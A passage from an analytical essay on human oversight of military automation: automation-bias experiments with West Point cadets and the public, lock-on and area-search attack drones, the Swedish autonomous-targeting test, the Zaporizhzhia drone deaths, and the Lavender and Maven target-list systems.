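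This design let researchers compare reactions to identical advice from an AI and a human. It also made the advice wrong about half the time, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be. No military would knowingly field an aid that performed no better than chance, so operators of a real system would see far fewer errors and, as Puscas warned about reliable automation, might be worse at catching them.

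### People who know a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people changed their answer after receiving advice, which they did 23% of the time. People switched slightly more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well in practice. They switched most often for a human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still being tested, perhaps because they thought a half-trained person would be worse than a half-trained machine.

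The study's best-known finding is that people with some knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's AI background from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and experience with programming and AI products. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated that people with the lowest scores switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with more background and 16% for those at the highest level. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those who know most rely on it about the right amount.

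The small rise from 20% to 25% has reasonable support. The later fall is less certain because few people in the study knew much about AI. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. By the published coefficients, the curve reaches 16% only at a score of 1. Nobody scored above 0.86, where the curve is still at about 19%.

Switching was also not always a mistake, since half of the advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn's accuracy figures are better evidence that knowledge helped. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

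### How often the cadets followed wrong advice

The cadets were taking West Point's required introductory course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 of them, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 45% completed the test. Kahn and colleagues (2026) compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers counted mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice. The table shows their results, with one added row that assumes the advice was wrong in exactly half of those rounds.

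| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Total rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, as a share of wrong-advice rounds only | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| The same, as estimated by regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are easy to misread, because the totals behind them seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. Nobody can follow wrong advice in those rounds, so including them roughly halves the error rate. Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The same calculation gives 1,560 for the public, and both numbers are close to the published totals.

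The regression gives higher figures because it uses only the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong and the researchers had the necessary data on the participant. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. By this estimate, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and members of the public more than one time in six. These figures are more useful for understanding how people respond when a machine is wrong, but they are imprecise because the cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

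These rates may understate the difference between the cadets and the public. A participant could switch to a wrong answer only if their first answer was right, and the cadets probably started with more right answers. If both groups were as accurate in these rounds as they were during practice, the cadets abandoned about 10% of the correct answers that the AI contradicted, and the public abandoned about 35%.

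### Whether anyone rejected good advice

Kahn and colleagues counted a response as algorithm aversion when the AI was right and the participant did not switch. The two groups had almost identical rates, about 44% and 45%, and both showed far more algorithm aversion than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

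However, the measure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI, so they had no reason to switch. If the AI was right in half of the rounds, about 90% of participants in both groups kept their first answer when the AI was right. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of those who kept their answer probably already agreed with the AI. The 44% and 45% figures do not show that people rejected nearly half of the good advice, or that aversion was more common than bias.

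A better measure would include only rounds in which the participant was wrong and the AI was right. Even then, some people would keep their answer because they were confident in it, without distrusting the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot fully separate confidence from distrust.

### Why the cadets did better

The simplest explanation is that the cadets could do the task. Even with no time limit, the matched public identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have got about 50%. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to trust their own guess over a well-tested adviser, so switching may be sensible even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

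The cadets still did better after the regression adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this being the whole explanation. But five practice pictures are a rough test of skill. Someone guessing every time would have about a 19% chance of getting four or five right, so the adjustment probably misses some of the difference in ability.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may have helped. Cadets there study combat decision-making and how to work with AI, and the academy's theme for 2024–25 was humans and machines. The cadets' average AI background score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the matched public. The researchers take this as a sign that the cadets had passed the stage at which a little knowledge leads to over-trust.

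The original study gives mixed support for that. Its raw averages peak at a score of around 0.2, which would put the cadets past the point of greatest risk, but its adjusted curve peaks at about 0.42, almost exactly where the cadets were. The two studies' scores are not fully comparable, because Kahn and colleagues weighted the parts differently. In their regression, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. If the academy made a difference, it may have been by teaching cadets to look carefully and stick to what they saw.

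The cadets were also all at an American academy and 72% male, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male. The three-year gap between the surveys matters too, because chatbots became widely used in that time, and by 2025 many students had seen an AI give a confident wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI. That may be true of the average person, but it is less convincing for university students under 26. Testing a new public sample alongside the cadets would have shown whether the gap affected the results.

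The experiment cannot show that West Point's training caused the result, because people were not randomly assigned to attend. The cadets are also not typical of the armed forces. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Believing the label

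The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. It made almost no difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The matched public switched at nearly the same rate for both descriptions, 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, but the cadets switch much less than the public in both.)

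Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration. The cadets did respond sensibly to the only information they had about the adviser's quality. But in this experiment the information was worthless, because both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. An officer with the same habit could put too much trust in a targeting system that its maker had tested extensively elsewhere.

### Three other tests on military personnel

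Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, though other researchers had already done related work. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (2024), Marchand, Maille and colleagues had 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots from the French military fly a simulated ground-attack mission. The pilots had to choose between information from a human and from an AI, each with a stated reliability. When the two were equally reliable, both groups preferred the human, the experienced pilots more strongly. Like trust, this preference does not show whether a pilot would notice a mistake.

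The test on the cadets used a survey form, with no radar picture, weapon controls or decision to fire. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment that was closer to operating a real weapon. In it, 81 Australian trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each gunner watched 12 clips of a stranger approaching and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, some of them wrong.

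The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. In one set of clips, the trainees shot a stranger carrying a camera much more often than they failed to shoot one carrying a rifle. Correct labels did not noticeably reduce these mistaken shootings. Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, so some may have ignored them. The trainees could also see the stranger for themselves. With only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

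*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study using a replica of a real Israeli targeting system, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" among 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, according to Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap was largest when many civilians were likely to be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

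The study is evidence against the idea that soldiers will automatically defer to a computer, but it does not show how well they recognise a computer's mistakes. Removing the gap also may not have been an improvement, because the extra detail could make people more willing to approve bad recommendations as well as good ones.

### What kind of training works

Researchers used to be pessimistic about training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an influential review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, and that it affected both experts and beginners. Some recent medical research supports this conclusion. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse at diagnosis than those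 who received sound ones. The course was not enough to prevent this, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because all of the physicians had taken it.

Experience seems to reduce the effect of wrong AI suggestions, but the effect remains large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

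A small German experiment gives a better idea of what training can change, because it compared two kinds directly. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*) taught engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two faults during training.

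In the test that followed, the aid missed a fault again. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. By the second missed alarm, the students who had only received the warning did almost as well as the others, since they too had now seen the aid fail. Failing to notice a fault that the aid misses is an error of omission. The cadet experiment could not measure such errors because the adviser never failed to flag a danger that the participant was supposed to notice.

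Later in the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Seeing the aid miss faults had taught students to watch for missing alarms, but not to doubt its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers and a colleague, students who saw wrong diagnoses during training checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely when the aid gave no alarm.

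The final analysis included only 23 students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference at the first missed alarm was very large. The results suggest that a general warning is much less effective than first-hand experience of a failure, and that operators need to experience each kind of failure separately. For a Patriot crew, that would mean some drills in which the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile and others in which a real missile never appears on the list of threats.

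## Attack drones: choosing one target or choosing an area

Air-defence crews mostly face aircraft and missiles that come towards them, whereas an attack drone flies out to find its target, often in populated areas. Its operator may lose contact with it before it strikes.

With lock-on guidance, a pilot marks one object on live video and the drone steers itself into it. With area search, people set a target profile, an area and a time limit, and the drone attacks something that matches the profile. A pilot who locks on has seen the target, though perhaps badly, but the people who launch an area search have not, because the drone hasn't found it yet.

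### Locking on to one object

Many attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. With lock-on, the pilot selects an object on the screen, such as a soldier, a bunker or a missile launcher. The drone keeps heading for that object even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the software to the focus tracking on an ordinary digital camera.

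The pilot identifies and selects the target in a single action, usually from a shaky, low-quality picture. The pilot may easily recognize a truck but struggle to see who is in it or what it is carrying. A box around the truck on the screen means only that the software is following it. Some crews also have a second drone overhead, which can give a steadier view and let another person question the choice.

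Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels, so a shadow or a line of trees can break the lock. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, says the software in its roughly $70 vision module can recognise the target itself and keep following it through shadows and tree cover. That should help the drone hit what the pilot chose. But when a truck disappears behind trees, the software has to determine whether the truck that comes out is the same one. It almost certainly is if the truck was alone in an empty field, but it may not be on a road with several similar trucks.

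### After the link drops

If the lock moves to another object, the pilot can see the mistake and stop the attack by steering away, but only while the video link works.

Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link to the pilot 400 metres from a parked truck. It arrives 20 seconds later. In that time someone could walk nearly 30 metres to the truck, or the drone's lock could switch to another vehicle passing in front of it, and the pilot would find out only afterwards, if at all.

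Links also tend to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot would have had the clearest view of the target and the best chance of noticing a medical marking or a child beside the truck. Defenders often put jammers near what they want to protect, and a drone close to the ground can lose its signal behind trees or buildings.

In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* (2026), Andreas Hellander, chief executive of the Swedish drone-software company Scaleout, said that a drone without a link usually continues a bounded task, returns, holds or lands, depending on the mission. A lock-on drone has to continue, because otherwise anyone with a jammer could stop the attack.

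Designers could still limit "continue" to mean that the drone finishes the attack only if it has kept the same object in view since the pilot marked it, and breaks off if it loses the lock. This would waste some drones when their targets passed behind a tree. Letting the drone search for the target again would save those attacks, but it would sometimes find the wrong vehicle. There is little public information about which rule Ukraine's drones follow, although the rule determines whether a pilot's choice still applies after the lock breaks.

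### How common lock-on is, and how often it goes wrong

Lock-on spread quickly. In June 2025, when the Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Russia and Ukraine were still racing to develop drones with this feature. A year later, Axe (2026) reported in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that FPV drones had begun to get AI guidance on a large scale in 2025. Fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones followed, and from spring 2026 Ukraine used them heavily against Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front.

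Ukraine makes millions of FPVs and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, but Axe does not say what share have AI guidance. Many pilots still fly without it. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Arms Trends in Ukraine*, writes that 100,000 Russian drone pilots were guiding drones by hand in August, but this figure seems to cover everyone in Russia's drone forces, so the number of pilots is probably lower.

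In most of these drones, a person still picks the target and software guides the final approach. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that machine vision has been used at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator has already chosen. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, also found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

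Much less is public about errors. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% with products his company sells, though he called the results preliminary. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* gives an earlier estimate that ordinary drones hit their targets 30–50% of the time and that AI might raise this to 80%.

A hit rate measures how often drones reach their targets, not how often pilots mark the wrong object or a lock moves from the right object to a wrong one. Suppose pilots attack 100 objects, including five civilian vehicles that they have mistaken for military ones. Raising the hit rate from 20% to 80% would increase the number of military objects destroyed from 19 to 76, and the number of civilian vehicles destroyed from one to four.

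The share of wrong hits stays at 5%, but the drones destroy four times as many civilian vehicles. Better guidance also helps bystanders, because far fewer drones fly off course and explode elsewhere. Whether lock-on reduces civilian harm overall depends on how carefully pilots choose targets and how crowded the area is, and a manufacturer's hit rate measures neither.

### Searching an area: Harpy and Harop

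A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft that can circle over an area before diving on a target. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for hostile radars, as described earlier. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, classes Harpy-type weapons with Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as systems that can attack without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

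That grouping is technically fair, but a Phalanx crew is on the ship that the gun is defending and can look around before switching on automatic mode, while a Harpy crew sends its weapon somewhere the crew may not be able to see. The Harpy crew can check which radar signatures are in the weapon's library, where the weapon will search and whether friendly radars are operating there, but it cannot check the particular radar that the Harpy will find. The original Harpy has no live video, so the crew cannot look at that radar before the dive.

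The Harop, a later weapon from the same manufacturer, has a camera and a data link. An operator can watch the video, choose a target and call off the dive. Used this way, it works more like a lock-on weapon than like the Harpy, although it can also home in on radar signals. Weapons called "loitering munitions" can therefore differ in whether the operator or the weapon selects the target.

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) extended their earlier work on air defence to these weapons. They catalogued the development history and automated functions of 24 models. They found that a person usually approves the attack, but that the technology makes it uncertain how much control that person has over a particular strike. They were also concerned about the weapons' use against people and in populated areas. In an article for the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Bode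 and Watts (2023) argue that this has set a bad precedent and that states need binding rules.

As with air defence, what crews actually do is mostly secret. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* is suitably cautious in saying that loitering munitions usually operate with human approval but "appear to have the potential" to use force without it. The paper's concern about precedent is still reasonable, because if a weapon can already complete an attack alone, an army under pressure can drop the approval step by changing an order or a setting.

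### The Swedish test

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a test range at Karlskoga in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, then flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. People had defined the mission and pressed the button to start it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar report. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

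Pixel Magazine (2026), in *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque*, describes a demonstration at a winter event run by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. Scaleout provided the AI, and NATO's backing consists of a place in DIANA, its accelerator programme for defence start-ups. The screen showed the type of military vehicle and an identification probability of 89%, and the attack followed automatically. People could read the score, but nobody had to respond to it before the strike. If that score was accurate, about one in nine labels like it would be wrong.

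Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how the software chose a target. The software scored every detected object on several weighted factors, and the drone flew towards the one with the highest score. The software kept updating this ranking, so the drone could switch to a more important target in mid-flight without human approval.

The company has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how much they matter. Suppose the software multiplies a target's military value by its confidence in the label, and a missile launcher is worth 10 points and a supply truck 3. An object that is 50% likely to be a launcher scores 5, while a truck identified with 95% confidence scores 2.85, so the drone would attack the possible launcher. Whoever sets the weights decides how much doubt to accept for a valuable target, perhaps weeks before launch. A minimum confidence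 level for any attack would prevent attacks on the most doubtful targets, if the confidence scores were accurate.

When the drone lost sight of its chosen target, it flew to the last known position and looked for the target there. This works well on an empty range, but on a busy road it could lead the drone to the wrong vehicle. If trucks are travelling in a line at 50 kilometres per hour, 100 metres apart, and the drone loses sight of one for 20 seconds, that truck will have moved about 280 metres. The third truck behind it will then be nearest to the last known position. Software that allowed for the target's speed would do better, unless the truck had turned off the road.

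Accounts of the test differ in some details. Scaleout lists the target types as a mobile missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, so the engineering vehicle may have stood in for one of these. Scaleout also describes a mission with no network connection, whereas InternetUA reports that the link stayed up throughout. If the link did stay up, the drone showed that it could work without an operator's instructions, but the pilot could probably have taken over at any time.

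The test was demanding for flying and tracking because it took place in fog and at −18°C. Target selection was much easier, since the published accounts mention no civilian traffic. Even a poor detector will mostly pick targets when almost every vehicle on the range is one.

### Who approves the software

Hellander told TechRadar that operating without a connection is different from operating without human authority. He wants records of which model ran on each drone, how it was trained and who approved it. People label the images used for retraining, and an operator approves a new model after testing it.

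These controls are sensible, but they apply to the model and not to the vehicle it selects. They may also make it harder for operators to know how far to trust the system. According to Pixel Magazine, Scaleout hopes its models will adapt from desert to city within a single day's operations. An operator who learned the model's weaknesses in the morning may be using a different model by evening. The new model could be better on average and still fail to recognise something the old one could.

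### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe its operators programmed it to fly to the station, where its software was supposed to choose the exact object to hit. The software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type.

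Much of the evidence that the drone was autonomous is the lack of any sign of remote control. Meduza reports that it had a camera but no antenna for an operator's signals, and that none of the six or so drones in its group was transmitting. Without an antenna, the drone could hardly have had a pilot. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers in the drones. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so they could read its terrain images and the code for the kinds of target it would attack. However, the investigators were working for one side in the war, and the New York Times photographed the wreckage of similar drones but did not publish any photographs of this one.

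As far as the reports show, the deaths seem to have occurred because the drone hit a building on the way, not because the software mistook a person or a house for a propane tank. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up fuel tanks at a petrol station in a city, where it could easily have killed customers and passers-by as well. Its operators had chosen the place in advance, and because the drone had no antenna, they could not call off the attack when people were there.

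Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country is also testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza found no reports of deaths from the tests. This is a marked change from the Kyiv Independent's earlier article, which said there was no chance Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones choose targets, because they spend so long flying over cities.

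### What people have checked before the strike

| Case | What people have checked | What can change afterwards | Chance to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-on, link working | The object on the screen | People may approach; the lock may move | Yes, if the pilot notices in time |
| Lock-on, link lost | The object as it looked before the link failed | The same things, with nobody watching | None |
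| Harpy | Radar types, search area and timing | Which radar it finds and who is nearby | None once it dives |
| Harop with an operator | The object on the video | People may approach | Yes, while the link works |
| Swedish test | Map, target types and priorities | Which vehicle ranks highest | Yes, a pilot was standing by |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | A petrol station and a type of object | Who is at the station; the drone's path | None |

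SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, and the Red Cross (2020) warn that autonomy can put more distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences. Lock-on adds seconds and a few hundred metres, while area search can add hours and many kilometres. In an area search, the operator also understands less about the attack, because the target is still only a description at launch. Sari argues that the legal duty to verify a target therefore continues after launch.

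Some systems are hard to place in the table because knowing that the operator marks an area doesn't establish whether anyone sees the target before the strike. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* describes an operator who marks an area, after which the drones coordinate when and how to strike. This would be area search if nobody saw the target first, but in some of these swarms the operator orders each strike after seeing the target on a reconnaissance drone's video, and the drones decide only which of them will drop the bomb.

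### Limits on area, time and target type

People who cannot check the target itself can still limit where and for how long the drone may search, and what it may attack. They can estimate the effect of the first two limits by multiplying the rate at which civilian vehicles arrive per unit of area by the size of the area and the length of the search.

Suppose the search area is empty at launch and two civilian vehicles then arrive per square kilometre per hour. A drone that searches one square kilometre for six minutes will encounter an average of 0.2 civilian vehicles, while one that searches ten square kilometres for an hour will encounter an average of 20. If the software mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for targets, 250 missions will produce about one false match with the short search and about 100 with the long one.

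These numbers are invented, and real traffic is not spread evenly, but the example shows why a commander should tighten the limits on area and time together. Halving the area halves the expected encounters, and halving the time as well cuts them to a quarter. The estimate also depends on a recent check that the area was empty, because a photograph taken in the morning is weak evidence that a road is empty in the afternoon.

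A small area searched for six minutes may contain no targets, which gives a commander a reason to widen the limits on area and time. Wider limits also make civilians more likely to come within reach. A limit on area works only if the drone can determine its position. Jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the control link, so the drone needs to be able to stay inside the boundary when navigating by camera.

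The limit on target type can matter more than the other two. The 2% error rate in the example assumes the software can tell military vehicles from civilian ones. If the target profile is just "truck", the software will correctly match every civilian truck, and the drone may attack any of them. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian software could distinguish a tank from a person, but that nobody had solved the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian.

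### A radar in open country and a truck on a road

An air-defence radar in open country is among the best land targets for area search. Few civilian objects give off a similar signal, and the radar usually serves a military purpose for as long as it is operating. Few people other than its crew are likely to be nearby.

Even here, the people who launch the weapon can be wrong about what it will hit. Both armies in Ukraine have used Soviet-designed air defences, so the type of radar does not always show which side owns it. The radar may also have moved next to a village since anyone last looked. If the radar's crew switches it off, the weapon may find another radar with a similar signal. Planners can reduce some of these risks before launch by telling friendly units to keep their radars off or by leaving populated places out of the search area.

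A truck on a civilian road is much harder to identify as a military target. Armies use ordinary trucks and vans, and the same vehicle can carry ammunition on one trip and vegetables on the next, a difference that may not be visible from above. An analyst might recognise a supply truck after watching it leave a military depot or travel in a convoy with armed escorts, but a drone that arrives later would not have observed this.

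This makes Ukraine's middle-strike campaign a difficult case. A convoy of military trucks near the front may be easy to recognise, but the further a drone flies behind the lines, the more of the traffic is likely to be civilian. A pilot who follows a convoy on video and locks on to one truck can base the decision on everything they have seen, while people who launch a drone to look for trucks along the same road must decide without most of that evidence.

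Better cameras and training data would reduce some errors, such as confusing a tractor with an armoured vehicle, but they would not reveal what a closed truck is carrying. A human approver would not know this either without separate evidence of where the truck had come from.

### Ray Ramos's case for human judgement

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

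In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) nonetheless argues that people should keep making such decisions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in controlled airspace, where there is little clutter. On a street in a war, though, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window might be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Soldiers interpret such scenes from behaviour and context. Software compares what its sensors detect with patterns it has learned, which Ramos does not consider judgement.

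This argument for human judgement draws on a case in which it failed. Ramos had good communications, air support and men he trusted, and every report supported the same conclusion. But the reports may have been weaker evidence than they seemed. Friendly soldiers would also have caused movement on a ridge, and the snipers and machine-gunners may have been looking at the same people. The intercepts showed that the enemy was close, but that would have been true wherever the other Rangers were.

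Ramos thinks a machine could have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. This is a much better use of software than asking it for a second opinion on the same movement. A live map of friendly positions might have settled the question, although Bryant and Smith's experiment suggests that a map running a few seconds late could have made things worse.

Ramos's strongest point is that a decision may need local knowledge that nobody can fully put into a target profile. A soldier on the street may know that a funeral is taking place, or that people in that village always run when they hear a drone. A pilot several kilometres away, looking at a grainy picture for a few seconds, may not know this either. Ramos makes a good case for people who know the place, but this does not show that any person at a screen will judge better than software.

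Software can also repeat one error many times. If Ramos misjudges a ridge, the mistake affects only that ridge, but if a thousand drones share a model that misclassifies a certain type of farm vehicle as a rocket launcher, each of them may attack such vehicles wherever they appear. The developers can correct the fault in every drone at once, but only after someone notices it, and a drone that destroys itself may leave little evidence.

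### Jamming, speed and live approval

Supporters of more autonomy reply that live approval is often impossible. Axe quotes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew FPV drones in Ukraine from late 2024 to early 2025 and found them "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming". A rule requiring contact until impact would have made many of his drones useless. Ukraine also has far fewer soldiers than Russia, so it has good reason to want each pilot controlling more drones.

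Jamming is a strong argument for lock-on, because a locked-on drone can still attack the object a pilot has chosen if the link fails. Since lock-on already provides this ability, jamming is a weaker argument for area search. It becomes a stronger one when the target is so far away that the drone loses contact long before anyone can see the target.

Even then, people may be able to choose a particular object in advance. In a test in western Ukraine, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle, and a cheap attack drone called the D4 used those images to find the same car. The Kyiv Independent reported that this could extend lock-on range to 100 kilometres or more. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. In a real attack, the car could have left in that time and a similar one could have parked in its place. The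 method still lets a person examine one target properly, and it works best against things that do not move.

Speed is the other reason for removing approval. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* describes a test in Florida in which one operator struck three targets. Lorenz Meier of the software company Auterion said afterwards that the aim was to reach the point where "decision-to-impact happens faster than the enemy can react". The operator still authorised the attacks, but if all three targets came up within 30 seconds, the operator would have an average of ten seconds for each, about the time a Patriot crew had for a veto in Iraq.

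Often, though, the attack can wait. If the operator needs another minute to look at a parked truck, the drone can circle, or another drone can come later. The delay may mean losing the target, and sometimes that puts the attacker's own soldiers at risk. The case for letting a drone attack without waiting for the operator is strongest when a mobile missile launcher is about to fire or drive away, especially in empty country. A supply truck on a public road is rarely as urgent and takes longer to identify.

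## Target lists made by software: Lavender and Maven

Software can propose targets long before anyone launches a weapon. The person who approves a proposal may see only a name with a score, or the coordinates of a building, whereas a pilot who locks a drone on to a truck has at least looked at the truck. The best-known examples are Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used to rate people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and the US military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and helps staff find targets and plan strikes.

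Lavender and Maven are decision-support systems, not weapons, so the US definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons do not cover them. Their approval step still works much like approval mode on a warship. Whether the person approving a target can recognise a wrong one depends on what evidence they are shown and how old it is.

### How a name got onto the list

Most public information about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the software learned what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common and searched for those features among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone rated above it became a potential target.

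A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, gives examples of features that could raise a person's rating in such a system. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses, which civilians fleeing a war also do.

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes the probable method, which one of the unit's officers had presented at a conference. Engineers train the software on a group of people labelled as militants and a much larger unlabelled group. Nobody has confirmed that the people in the unlabelled group are civilians, so it is hard to count how often the software flags a civilian by mistake. The labels may also have been too broad, since one of +972's sources said that the training data for Lavender's "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers.

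Before the war, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it. +972's sources described a much shorter process for junior militants in the first weeks of the war. An officer briefly checked a name that Lavender had marked and entered it into Where's Daddy?, tracking software that sent an alert when the person seemed to be at home. An officer then marked the house for bombing, subject to an estimate of civilian deaths.

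### A check that took 20 seconds

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. +972 Magazine reports that after that, officers no longer had to find out why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people. If the 90% figure applied to all of them, about 3,700 were not affiliated with Hamas.

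A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds checking that each target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said telling a male voice from a female one did not take long.

The check was quick because it tested very little. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but if another man had the phone, his voice would seem to confirm the target.

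Suppose the software marks 1,000 people and 100 of them are not militants. If half of those 100 are women, checking that each target is male removes 50 people and lowers the share of wrong targets from 10% to about 5%. If only ten are women, the share falls to about 9%.

B. said he did dozens of these checks a day. At 20 seconds each, even 90 would take only half an hour, so lack of time does not fully explain why he kept each check so short, although he presumably had other work. The procedure required nothing more. An extra ten minutes would have helped only if he had used them to look for different evidence, such as who had been using the phone that week.

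### The denial and the later reporting

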